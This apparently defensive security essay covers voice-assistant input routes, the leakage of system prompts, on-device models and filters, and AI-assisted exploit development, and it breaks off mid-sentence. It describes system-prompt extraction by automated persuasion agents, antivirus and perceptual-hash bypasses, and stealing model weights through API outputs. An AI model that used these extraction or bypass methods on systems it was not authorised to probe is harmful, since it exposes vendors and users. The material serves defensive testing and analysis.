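A reviewer should start at the recogniser and work backwards, asking what can change the microphone's signal and which programs can supply audio or text. The manual is a poor starting point because it describes only the routes the maker intended. McKee and Noever counted 81 combinations of assistants, devices and media through which a command might arrive. That is too many to test one by one, but most of them share a few physical or software routes:

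| Route | What to test | If a command gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound and near-ultrasound | A harmless command at many frequencies, distances and angles | Check for matching high and low frequencies, and choose a less susceptible microphone for the next model |
| Vibration | The device on metal, glass and wooden surfaces | Add soft feet or change the casing |
| Light | Each microphone separately, then all of them together | Shield the microphones, and reject commands that reach only one |
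| The device's own loudspeaker | Wake words played by Bluetooth, radio, calls and outside apps | Ignore wake words in the device's own output, and require a button press for pairing |
| Other loudspeakers | Commands from a television, a laptop and a video call | Record what the microphones picked up, including high frequencies, and look for repeated commands across many homes |
| Software | Anything that can pass audio or text to the assistant, including factory test commands | Remove it from products, or demand a key |

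Testers need the finished product, since the casing can affect the result, as it probably did for the Samsung phone. They also need to try more than one set-up. In DolphinAttack, an LG Nexus 5X responded at only one frequency, so a tester who missed that frequency would have declared the phone safe. When Esposito and colleagues played "call mom" in their best synthetic voice, the command scored 2 out of 10 for reliability with the Echo in the open and 8 with it near a wall. A maker should also repeat the tests whenever it changes its microphone supplier, even if the software stays the same.

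Closing an input route is best because it leaves nothing for an attacker to evade. A maker can remove a factory test command or stop strangers from pairing by voice, but the microphone still has to accept sound. Filtering is the next best option, and the maker should test each filter against someone who knows how it works. Monitoring the routes that remain open requires the device to record how each command arrived as well as its content. A log entry containing only "unlock front door, 3:12 a.m." would look the same whether the command came from the owner, a laser or a paired phone outside the wall.

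Owners can keep the speaker out of sight of the windows, and SciTechDaily reports that the SurfingAttack team suggests putting the phone on a tablecloth. But these measures help only people who have heard of the attack, so a maker that keeps quiet about a route it has found keeps its customers from using them. When the maker can neither close a route nor filter it reliably, protection has to come from limiting what a spoken command can do.

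## Estimating how long prompts, filters and on-device models stay secret

An undocumented input channel can stay hidden for years because few people have a reason to look for it. Prompts, filters and models are more exposed, since customers use them every day and often have the files on their own phones. These secrets usually get out in one of four ways: someone questions the system and works backwards from its answers; someone takes apart the app or device that contains the secret; the system sends out more detail than anyone needs, such as a score in an email header; or the company publishes the secret by mistake.

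The hidden instructions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, came out in three of these ways in the first half of 2026. Researchers got them by asking the assistant, others extracted them from the installed program, and Anthropic accidentally published the source code. An estimate of how long something will stay secret can therefore be far too long if it considers only one route.

### Asking a model for its system prompt

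In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) first simply asked Claude Code for its system prompt, and it gave them the whole text, which was 6,973 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. Its subagents, the helper models it gives parts of a job to, refused at first to reveal their prompts, but Claude Code obtained them after the researchers told it to use more persuasive tactics.

The team then built an agent that does this automatically. It has 28 tactics, half of them single messages and half longer conversations, and it gives each tactic s a score:

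score(s) = r(s) + √2 × √(ln N / n(s))

Here r(s) is the tactic's success rate so far, n(s) is the number of times the agent has tried it, and N is the total number of attempts. After ten attempts, a tactic that worked three times out of six scores about 1.4, while one that failed on its only try scores about 2.1, so the agent tries it again. The agent can find out which tactics work on a model without knowing anything about the model's defences.

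With at most 20 attempts per model, the agent succeeded on all 41 models tested. It needed only a single direct request for 33 of them. On average, it took 4.8 turns of conversation for the 12 models with secret weights, 2.4 for the 23 with public weights, and 1.3 for six versions that hobbyists and others had fine-tuned. GPT-5.2-Codex took up to 11 turns.

The 100% success rate overstates how much was extracted. Zheng and colleagues did not have the real prompts for most of the models, so they counted a success when different attempts produced similar answers. Only 2% of the results were word for word, and 29% contained detailed rules. The other 68% gave little more than the model's identity and general principles such as honesty, which a model might produce from its training without a hidden prompt. Consistent answers can also be false. Eleven models named the wrong developer, and six of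 them never gave the right one.

The method did better in two cases where the researchers could check it. Its version of Grok 4.1 Fast's prompt scored 0.89, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, against the text that xAI, Grok's maker, had published. Its version of one Claude Code subagent's prompt scored 0.94 against text extracted from the program. An attacker often doesn't need the exact words, because someone who learns that a model gives fuller answers in an "educational context" can claim to be a teacher.

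Telling a model to keep its prompt secret hardly helps. Researchers tested four leading models of the time with prompts they had written themselves. The average similarity between the extracted and real prompts was 0.72 with no protection and 0.68 with a simple instruction not to reveal the prompt. Claude Opus 4.5 leaked slightly more with the instruction than without it. Giving the models a detailed description of known extraction tactics reduced the average to 0.59. It is hard to say how much of this similarity an attacker could have achieved by guessing, since prompts for AI assistants tend to resemble each other.

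Prompts are harder to extract when they are long or when the system outputs little. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried an older attack on 150 prompts, from simple ones of about 100 tokens to commercial ones of more than 4,000. The attack recovered less as the prompts became longer and included more tools and rules. It also did worse when software removed the model's reasoning from the output. A speaker that only unlocks a door or stays silent should reveal even less.

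Li and colleagues regained some of this ground with a method that reconstructs a prompt section by section. They tested it on a chatbot using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and on six agents that operate phones, websites and computers. They also measured how useful the stolen prompt was:

added success = success rate of a later attack with the stolen prompt − success rate without it

The method outperformed earlier ones on this measure by an average of 30.5% across the six agents. The improvement was 34.3% in how closely a copy using the stolen prompt behaved like the original, but only 12.2% in similarity of wording. A company that checks only for leaks of its exact wording may therefore underestimate the loss.

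Similarity scores can also mislead in the other direction. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the real prompt tells an agent to read the user's calendar and summarise coming events. A false version that tells the agent to refuse scored 84 out of 100 on a common measure of word overlap, while a correct paraphrase scored 27. A buyer told that a defence halved the similarity score should ask what the score measures.

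A maker can also look for suspicious questions. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a classifier that rates each query's risk from 0 to 1. It works well on crude attempts in a single message, but less well on attackers who adapt over several turns. It seems sensible to plan as if a determined customer can learn the main rules of a chatbot's prompt within a day. The maker can rewrite the prompt in hours, but the customer can then ask again.

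### Writing a prompt that anyone may read

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, also advises companies in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. Even if the exact wording never leaks, attackers can work out many of the prompt's rules by using the system and watching how it responds. OWASP therefore recommends keeping passwords and other credentials out of the prompt.

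Suppose a smart speaker's prompt includes a rule to ask for a PIN before unlocking a door. If the lock maker's server checks the PIN, a burglar gains almost nothing by reading the rule. But if the prompt contains the PIN itself, anyone who extracts the prompt can unlock the door. And if the language model checks the PIN, a burglar may find wording that gets the model to unlock the door without it.

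One of OWASP's own examples, a bank's chatbot, fits this advice badly. The chatbot's prompt mentions a transfer limit of $5,000 a day, which OWASP says should stay confidential, but many customers could discover the limit by trying to transfer $5,001. The real danger is that the chatbot might be the only thing enforcing the limit, which is why OWASP also recommends enforcing such limits outside the model.

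xAI has published Grok's prompt online, and the prompts of two programming assistants, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI, are in their open-source code. The makers of Cursor, Perplexity and Copilot CLI do not publish theirs. Zheng and colleagues tried to extract prompts by asking each of these products except Grok. They reported similarities of 0.87 for Gemini CLI, 0.67 for Codex CLI, and between 0.62 and 0.68 for the other three. The scores for those three are less reliable because there is no published official text to compare the extracted prompts with.

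Five products are too few to isolate the effect of secrecy, but the closed prompts were not clearly harder to extract than Codex CLI's published one. Secrecy still gives vendors an advantage over competitors, who can copy a published prompt exactly but have to reconstruct a hidden one. It also makes attackers do some work to find rules against jailbreaks or the limits of a content filter, both of which appeared in the extracted prompts. A vendor that publishes its prompt gives up this modest security benefit, but its engineers know from the start that the product has to be safe when attackers have read the prompt.

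### Taking models out of apps

A company can encrypt a model it ships in an app, but the phone has to decrypt the model to run it, much as the DVD had to carry its own key.

For *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), Sun, Sun and colleagues collected 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese stores and found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the phone. Of these, 602 (41%) left their models unencrypted, so stealing one took little more than downloading and unpacking the app. Only 26% of the apps with on-device models on Google Play encrypted them, compared with 66% on the Chinese store 360 Mobile Assistant.

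The researchers then tested 82 apps that seemed to have protected models. They ran the apps on their own phones and searched the memory for decrypted models, using ordinary tools and simple methods. They got the model to run in only 29 apps, partly because some of the others required a local bank account or phone number. They extracted models from 18 of the 29, or 62% (the paper says 66%). That is only 22% of all 82 apps, but the 53 apps in which the model didn't run were mostly untested rather than safe.

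One loan company encrypted its models, packed them together and encrypted the package too. The researchers still found the decrypted models in memory. Extra layers of encryption help little if the app decrypts the models into memory that the phone's owner can read.

App makers often buy models from the same suppliers, so the 18 successful extractions affected 347 apps. One model, which checks whether a camera is looking at a live person, was in 81 apps. Someone who extracted it from a photo app could study ways to fool it and then try them on a bank's app. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (2026) describes the same danger for devices in general.

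These figures are old, but more recent ones are similar. Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, collected about 210,000 Android apps dating from 2020 onwards and found 16,500 models. They could extract 48.8% of the models directly from the app files, or 33.8% counting each distinct model once. The rate rose over the four years they covered, even though more defences had become available.

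The 2020 memory-search tool was less successful against encrypted models this time. Nayan and colleagues tried it on ten of them and recovered no complete, usable model. Some apps blocked the tool or required local accounts, and the tool had trouble telling where a model began and ended in memory. The poor results may be due to the tool's age as much as to better protection. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) reports that a different tool, DeMistify, automatically reused the models in 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps (83%), despite encryption and disguised code.

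In a wider review, *Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) conclude that attackers can extract entire models, but that many attacks on such systems rest on strong assumptions. They describe the existing defences as partial and costly. A speaker company can expect an unencrypted wake-word model to stay secret only until somebody unpacks the software. Encryption may add weeks or years, depending mostly on how many skilled people want the model, so a company should not count on it to protect the model for the speaker's lifetime.

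### Two filters that customers could inspect

The antivirus program Cylance PROTECT used a neural network to decide whether a file was malicious. Since the program ran on customers' computers, two researchers at the Australian company Skylight Cyber could study how it turned a file into features and scored them. They found it strongly favoured files resembling a popular video game. According to SC Media, Cylance's programmers had put some of the game's files on a list of safe programs, perhaps to prevent false alarms.

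The researchers added strings of text from the game to malicious files, which still worked. TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reports that this got all of the ten most common malicious programs of May 2019 past the filter, and close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. Cylance disputed that the bypass was "universal" and found a 50% success rate in its own tests, but even at that rate an attacker whose first file failed could try another.

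The secret weakness became public on 18 July 2019, the day Cylance learned of it, and the company released a patch three days later. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a security notice sponsored by the US government, says the patch should stop the particular strings but probably did not end the problem. Cylance had removed the features that were easiest to manipulate, but the centre thought attackers could almost certainly still get past the filter by manipulating the remaining ones. It also expected the researchers' method, which was still public after the patch, to work on other security products that use machine learning.

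Apple had a similar experience in August 2021, soon after announcing a plan to look for known images of child sexual abuse on its customers' devices. The plan used NeuralHash, which converts each picture into a short string of bits, called a hash, for comparison with the hashes of known images. As *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) explains, a neural network first reduces the picture to a list of numbers, z. A second step then compares z with fixed lists w(1), w(2) and so on:

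bit i = 1 if w(i) · z ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

Each w(i) defines a dividing line, and the bit records which side of it the picture falls on. Slightly cropping or brightening a photo usually leaves it on the same side of every line, so its hash stays the same. But someone with the network can look for changes that put an unrelated picture on the same sides as the photo, which gives it the same hash.

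iOS 14.3, which Apple released in December 2020, already contained an early version of NeuralHash. A programmer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar found it "hidden under obfuscated class names", according to a post that iHorseHead copied to a MacRumors forum, and rebuilt it in Python. Ygvar published the details on 18 August. *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021) reports that within hours someone else claimed to have made two different images with the same hash.

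Apple responded that it would not use this version, which was not final. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* argues that the collision was unsurprising and changed little. Colliding pictures have to exist, because there are far more possible pictures than hashes. But the case gives some idea of how long disguised names can hide a model. This one had been on millions of phones for eight months without attracting public attention, and people found it about two weeks after Apple's announcement gave them a reason to look.

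### Copying a model through its answers

A model that stays on its maker's servers is much better protected, but its answers can still give away some of its weights. A language model ends by calculating a score for every token it might produce next:

scores = W × g(p)

For each prompt, the model's earlier layers produce a list of h numbers, which the last layer, W, expands into perhaps 100,000 scores. If h is 2,048, every list of scores is a combination of the same 2,048 basic patterns, whatever the prompt. An attacker who collects more than 2,048 complete lists of scores can count the patterns and so discover h. The attacker can also use the patterns to recover W, apart from an unknown mixing of its columns.

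In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this method on OpenAI's models with the company's permission. OpenAI showed customers only the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, but it let them raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. By combining the two features, the researchers could reconstruct the complete lists of scores.

| OpenAI model | Cost of finding h | Cost of recovering the last layer |
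|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | About $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | About $8,000 (estimate) |

To protect OpenAI's weights, the researchers did not recover the last layers of the two larger models. They knew of no way to extend the attack to earlier layers and saw no immediate practical use for the last layer alone. So although the attack was cheap, most of each model stayed secret.

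OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers had suggested several ways to do this, such as not letting customers adjust scores and see probabilities in the same query, because that combination made the attack ten times cheaper. These changes protect later models, but attackers keep whatever they have already copied. Another team discovered the same weakness at about the same time, so persuading one group not to publish would not have kept it secret for long.

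An attacker can make a working copy of a model without the original weights. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes copying commercial embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers that a search engine can compare. The researchers paid about $88 for outputs from OpenAI's model and $68 for outputs from Cohere's, then trained their own model to imitate them. They estimated the total cost of such a theft at under $300.

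Cohere's model was easier to copy, probably because it was a variant of BERT, a public model that the researchers also used for their copy. Cohere's published tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, revealed the connection. A company that lists its secrets should also check what its published files reveal about them.

### Secrets that companies send out themselves

Sometimes an attacker does not need to design special queries, because the system routinely sends out too much information. The security company Proofpoint filtered email with a machine-learning model and wrote the model's scores into message headers. According to the public record of the flaw, which Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) quotes, someone could collect these scores, train a copy of the model, and use the copy to write malicious emails that would score well. Proofpoint pointed out that customers commonly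 used the model, a spam detector, together with another scoring service, so fooling it would not necessarily get an email delivered.

System prompts can leak this way too. OSV's *Open WebUI Exposes System Prompt to Regular User [Non-Admin]* (2026) records that in some versions of Open WebUI, a program for running chatbots, the server sent the administrator's system prompts to every user who logged in, along with the list of available models. Training the model to refuse questions about its prompt would not have prevented this, because users could read the prompt without asking the model. A reviewer should look at everything the server sends, including the parts that the app never shows.

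A company can also expose its secrets by accident when it releases software. On 30 March 2026, Anthropic published version 2.1.88 of Claude Code with a source map, a file that lets people recover a program's readable original code from its scrambled form. This exposed nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines of code, according to The Hacker News (2026). Expert Insights' *Anthropic Accidentally Leaks Claude Code Source In npm Release Mistake* (2026) reports that the material included system prompts and switches for unreleased features. Anthropic withdrew the version, but by then people had made more than 40,000 copies on GitHub, according to *Inside Claude Code*.

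Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release, which it said exposed no customer data or credentials. The release revealed design secrets but no keys, so the company did not have to replace anyone's password. Days earlier, Fortune (2026) had reported that Anthropic had accidentally made nearly 3,000 other files public, including a draft announcement of an unreleased model.

Accidents are hard to predict, but frequent releases make them more likely. If each release has a probability p of exposing a secret, and mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one exposure in n releases is

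1 − (1 − p)^n

If each release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the secret, a product with 200 releases has about an 18% chance of exposing it. The real probability is unknown and surely differs between companies, but a maker that releases software every week should not assume that its source code will stay private for ten years.

The table gives rough estimates for products similar to those above.

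| Secret | Usual route out | Time or cost to discovery | Can the company repair the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rules of a system prompt | Answers to queries | Often one message, and seldom more than a day | Only briefly, since people can extract the new prompt too |
| Unencrypted model in an app | Inspection of the app | Minutes once someone looks | No, because it cannot recall copies |
| Encrypted model in an app | Inspection of memory while the app runs | Days to years, depending on the app and the attacker's skill | No, though a new version may be harder to extract |
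| Weakness in a filter on customers' devices | Inspection of the program | Weeks to months once skilled people take an interest | Partly; Cylance sent out a patch in three days, but similar weaknesses probably remained |
| Last layer of a hosted language model | Answers to queries | $4 to about $8,000 in 2024, before providers changed their interfaces | For later models, by restricting the interface |
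| Behaviour of a hosted embedding model | Answers to queries | Under $300 in 2024 | No, because the copy works without the original |
| Scores from a spam filter | Excess detail in email headers | As long as it takes to collect enough messages | Partly, by removing the scores and retraining the filter |
| Source code | Accidental publication | About a day after the mistake | No, once thousands of people have copies |

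## Pricing the discovery of hidden code and unpublished flaws

An attacker can study a program without leaked source code. Customers receive the compiled version, the machine instructions their device runs, and a decompiler can turn these into something resembling source code. But most of the names and much of the structure are missing, so working out what the program does used to take a specialist days or weeks. Few people had the skill, so companies could delay attackers by shipping only compiled programs.

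The same shortage protected quiet fixes, in which a company repairs a flaw without saying what was wrong. Anyone with the old and new versions can compare them, and the differences point to the flaw. This puts customers who have not yet installed the update at risk.

*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) gives figures from before AI could do this work. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's patch. A public exploit (a working attack program) for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw, took about two weeks to appear. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. When an attack appeared is only a rough guide to how much work it took. WannaCry is an especially poor guide because its makers used an exploit that had leaked from the US National Security Agency.

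### Windows without the source code

Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic tested how quickly the company's Claude models could do the same job. They chose 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, from January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended. Each flaw could let an ordinary user take full control of the computer.

The models received what an attacker would have on the day of the patch: the old and new compiled files, Microsoft's short public notice, and its published debug symbols, which show function names. The researchers also supplied a decompiled version of the old file and a list of the changed functions. The models had three attempts at each flaw on a running copy of Windows, with no internet access.

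The first task was to crash Windows by triggering the right flaw. Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, did this for 18 of the 21 flaws. The first crash took 31 minutes, and all 18 came within six hours, for about $2,200 in total. Among weaker models, Opus 4.8 succeeded on 15, and Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 on 13 each.

Taking full control was much harder, and only Mythos Preview succeeded. It built eight different exploits for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. The slowest took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and took full control through one rated "unlikely".

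The times are for the fastest of three attempts at each flaw, with work on all the flaws starting at once. They also leave out about two hours of decompiling and comparing files. An attacker who worked through the flaws one by one would need longer, but probably much less than the month that was once typical.

The effect on customers depends on how fast they update:

time at risk = max(0, time to update − time to exploit)

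Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for updating company computers, forces a restart on day 11. A computer that updates that day is never at risk from an exploit that takes 30 days to develop, but it is at risk for almost 11 days from one that takes six hours.

### Why the Firefox results do not settle the value of hiding source

Xiao and colleagues ran a similar test on Firefox, whose source code is public. They used 18 security fixes for the part of the browser that runs JavaScript, the language of interactive web pages.

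| | Windows kernel | Firefox's JavaScript engine |
|---|---|---|
| What the model saw | Compiled files, without source code | The changes to the source code |
| Public notice about the flaw | Supplied | Withheld |
| Flaws triggered | 18 of 21 (86%) | 14 of 18 (78%) |
| First and last success | 31 minutes and under 6 hours | 12 minutes and about 3 hours |
| Full exploits | 8 | 8 |
| Test of a full exploit | An ordinary user gains full control of the computer | A script reads a secret file that it should not be able to reach |

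The Windows and Firefox results don't show that hiding the source code made no difference to the number of exploits, or that it doubled the time, because the programs, kinds of flaw and tests of success were all different. The Windows attackers had Microsoft's notice to guide them. The Firefox test used only the browser's JavaScript engine, and each attempt at a full exploit started from a crash that a model had already produced. To isolate the effect of hiding source code, a test would have to give a model the same flaws in the same program, with and without the source.

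The Windows results do, however, show that if the model triggered a flaw within six hours without the source code, hiding the source cannot have delayed it by more than those six hours plus the preparation time. Hiding the source might be why it never triggered the other three flaws.

The Firefox results are a better test of quiet fixes. For each flaw, the model knew which component was affected and how serious Mozilla thought the flaw was, but it had no public notice, bug report or copy of the maintainers' test. It still triggered 14 of the 18 flaws. Mozilla's fixes typically appeared in its public code 19 days before the release that delivered them to users, and Mythos Preview needed just under an hour for its first full exploit.

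The study did not test deliberately obfuscated code or a quiet fix in closed code, which a speaker maker would probably want to rely on. Compiling removes names and structure as a side effect, but a company can also scramble the order of a program's steps to confuse anyone who decompiles it. That could well raise the price of discovery, though the Windows results don't show by how much.

### Finding a flaw from a rumour

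In these tests, the patch showed the model roughly where to look. Finding an unknown flaw means searching a whole program, perhaps without knowing whether there is anything to find. In August 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, reported that even a vague hint could now be enough to find a flaw.

Madhavapeddy, quoted by Willison (2026), describes how maintainers shared a patch for discussion, a stage that normally takes a few days. Within about ten minutes, a website was receiving requests that tested for the type of flaw the patch addressed, which suggested that automated programs were watching the public code. Madhavapeddy also found that AI agents could locate the flaw from a rough idea of what it was, according to a passage quoted in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026). This is one expert's experience with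 familiar software, so it does not show how often a rough idea is enough to find a flaw.

Part of a rumour's value is that it tells attackers where to spend their money. If scanning one program costs c and has a probability p of turning up a serious flaw, then on average

cost per flaw = c / p

Discourse (2026), which makes open-source forum software, says an AI scan of its code costs about $2,000 at full price, or around $50 on a subsidised subscription. If only one program in 100 has a serious flaw that such a scan would find, an attacker paying full price would spend $200,000 on average to find one. A reliable rumour that names the program cuts this to $2,000, even without details of the flaw.

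Something close to this happened in October 2026 with a flaw in PHP, the software behind around 70% of websites. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement from Dan Lorenc, who runs Chainguard, a company that supplies secured versions of open-source software. Lorenc says one of the flaw's discoverers told Chainguard on a Friday that something was coming in PHP. That night his team found the same flaw by giving a leading AI model the basic prompt "find bad vulnerabilities in PHP". Chainguard received the full details the next day and confirmed the match.

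### The broken PHP embargo

By then, a small group had been keeping the flaw secret for over nine weeks while it prepared a fix. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces the problem to 2024, when a developer saw the first signs of it while repairing something else. Nobody knew a practical way to exploit it, and the security team could not agree on a repair. On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif reported that an attacker could use it to take over a server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day, and another firm, Wiz, did so on 24 August.

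The repair was slow because it touched about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code, according to Pearlman's *PHP2Shell* (2026). The group planned to publish on Thursday 22 October. On the Tuesday before, the catalogue numbers of two critical flaws began circulating online. Threat Landscape's *PHP Core RCEs CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619 Leak Early* (2026) traces the leak to a now-removed post on the forum Hacker News that also gave the planned date. Pearlman reports that Calif then published a video of its own exploit by mistake.

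The PHP team brought the release forward to Wednesday afternoon, but Chainguard shipped software containing the fix more than six hours earlier. Anyone who obtained it could compare it with the old version. Gooding (2026) reports in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches* that the PHP Foundation accused Chainguard of breaking the embargo. Lorenc said that reports of attacks justified shipping early. Barnes (2026) argues in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports do not hold up and that the decision was wrong.

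Whoever is right about Chainguard, attackers may have known about the flaws before the public leak. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them four days before the patches, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). That was three days before the leak. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the Wednesday.

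The embargo gave the developers ten weeks to work on a difficult repair. But at least four organisations found the flaw separately, so the group's silence alone could not have kept it secret. PHP and OCaml are open source, however, and an attacker who heard a rumour about a closed program would have more work to do.

### Closing the source in response

Some organisations had already decided that publishing their code was too dangerous. Cal.com, which makes scheduling software, closed its source in April 2026. *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why* (Pumfleet, 2026) compares open code to "giving attackers the blueprints to the vault", now that AI can search it systematically. The company still publishes a version for hobbyists, but its commercial version had already diverged considerably, including in how it handles logins, so old public copies are a less reliable guide to the software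 Cal.com now runs.

Discourse replied that AI can also attack compiled programs and running services, and that a web application sends much of its code to every visitor's browser anyway. Closing the source would mainly reduce the number of defenders who could inspect all of it. Discourse also suspected that companies close their code mostly for commercial reasons.

The point about running services is strong, but one of Discourse's main examples is weaker. Its latest monthly release fixed 50 security problems that AI scans had found. Discourse ran those scans itself, and a company with closed code can do the same. Openness helps when outsiders find flaws that the company's own scans miss, or when publishing the code pushes the company to scan more often, as Discourse says it does.

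NHS England made a similar decision on a larger scale, telling staff to make all code private by default from 11 May 2026, with rare exceptions. It gave Mythos as an example of the AI models behind the change. Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026) quotes a security adviser, Saif Abed, who called this a "sensible temporary step" but wanted a published assessment of the threat. Researchers who had used Mythos to find flaws in NHS software gave the warning that led to the order. One of them, Vlad-Stefan Harbuz, said that restricting access "will not improve security", according to HSJ (2026).

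Terence Eden, who used to lead work on open technology for the NHS, objects in *NHS Goes To War Against Open Source* (2026) that others had already copied the code. OpenSSF's *Open by Default After AI* (2026) also says independent researchers had archived it. This makes the NHS's case weaker than Cal.com's, at least until the NHS changes its private code enough for the old copies to mislead an attacker.

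The UK government's digital service answered three days after the deadline with *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*. The guidance says that source code saves attackers some time and that AI may increase this advantage, but that it is usually small compared with the effect of unfixed flaws and slow repairs. It tells departments to keep code open unless they can name the attacker, what publication would add, and how it could realistically lead to harm. But it also tells them to leave out details such as security thresholds where publishing these would make an attack much easier.

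NHS England has not changed course. Between May and November, it and related organisations withdrew about a third of their public code collections, according to *Public code does not stay public by itself* by the free software campaigner Näder (2026).

Neither side has measured how much closing the source code delays an attacker who uses AI. Anderson's result that openness helps attackers and defenders equally assumes immediate repairs, but repairs are lagging. The password company 1Password had AI generate 6,080 candidate fixes for six complex flaws. Antipov (2026) reports in *ИИ окончательно разрушает «безопасность через неясность»* that only 26% solved the problem without significantly changing how the program behaved. A delay could therefore help, but only if the organisation uses it to make repairs.

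### A speaker's firmware and its servers

Hiding a voice assistant's code probably works much better on the company's servers than in the speaker's firmware, the built-in software that is in every customer's home. Antipov describes a laptop owner who used Claude Code to take apart the firmware of an HP computer, found its protection against changes, and opened 55 hidden settings. A speaker may be harder to study than Windows, because its maker need not publish debug symbols and an attacker may have to read the firmware from a chip. But the speaker may also take longer to update. Xiao and colleagues expect that as exploits get cheaper, connected devices whose firmware only the vendor can change will become more exposed.

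An attacker also pays only once for a flaw that every speaker shares. If an exploit costs $2,000, as in the Windows test, and 100,000 speakers have not yet installed the update, the cost is two cents per speaker. The maker should therefore assume that attackers will use a firmware update to find the flaw it repairs within hours or days of its release, and should deliver the update to all speakers as fast as is safe.

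The code on the maker's servers is better hidden. Outsiders can't compare its old and new versions, so they have to learn about flaws by sending requests, which the maker can limit and record. The maker can also repair its servers quickly, as Discourse does when it sends a patch within hours to all the forums it hosts. The advantage is smaller where the service uses open-source software such as PHP, because attackers can study that software elsewhere.

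If a device's firmware and the maker's servers share a flaw, the maker should repair the servers before it ships the firmware update, because the update would show attackers how to attack the servers.

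## Testing with the secret given away and measuring what hiding adds

Estimates of how long a secret will last can be wrong by years, because they depend on what attackers will try and what someone will leak. A company can tell some testers the secret to find out, much more reliably, how often attackers who knew it would succeed.

### Informed and uninformed testers

Suppose the maker of a speaker that can unlock doors hires two groups of testers and gives them the same goal, equipment and number of days. The informed group gets the recogniser's weights, the filter's code and thresholds, the system prompt and a list of every known input channel, but not the test household's PIN or the access token for its lock. The uninformed group gets only what any customer has: a speaker from a shop, the app and the public documentation.

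The test then has four steps:

1. The maker writes down its claim, for example that nobody outside the house can open the door within a week without the PIN. In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues point out that unless a claim specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, no experiment can prove it wrong.
2. The informed testers attack, work out why each attempt failed, and change their methods.
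3. The maker records how often they succeed, how long they need and whether its own monitoring notices them.
4. The uninformed testers then attack under the same rules, and the maker records the same things.

The informed testers' success rate shows how much protection the maker can count on. The difference between the groups shows what hiding adds for now:

value of hiding = informed success rate − uninformed success rate

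A maker should run the informed test first, because a low success rate from uninformed testers may tempt it to stop testing. Carlini had included an uninformed test in an earlier paper, and the 2019 guidelines ask researchers not to treat that test as a precedent.

A company could save money by hiring one group of testers and testing it twice, before and after telling it the secret. But the testers would have had practice by the second round, so the difference would probably overstate the value of hiding. *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) lists this learning effect among the weaknesses of an early trial in which the same team took part four times.

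Small groups also give only a rough estimate of the difference. If 8 of 20 informed testers and 2 of 20 uninformed testers open the door, hiding seems to be worth 30 percentage points. With n testers in each group and success rates p and u, the margin of error is about

2 × √( p(1 − p)/n + u(1 − u)/n )

which here is 26 points. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from 4 points to 56. The maker's original claim does not need such precision, because a single tester who opens the door without the PIN disproves it.

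Skilled testers are worth their cost because random trials rarely find the failures an attacker looks for on purpose. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one in a billion inputs. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so the system looks perfect, but an attacker can search systematically and needs to find only one such input.

### Defences that masked the gradient

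Telling testers everything about a system helps only if they use the information, as researchers who defended image classifiers learned between 2018 and 2020.

Some defences spoil the gradient that attackers with a model's internals normally follow to find inputs that fool it, but those inputs still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking. Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, treats it as a form of secret design. It makes the attacker's work harder, but an attacker can get around it, for instance by preparing the attack on another model whose gradient still works.

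*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted in 2018, all of which were supposed to withstand attackers with white-box access. Seven relied on masking, and the researchers found a way around each kind:

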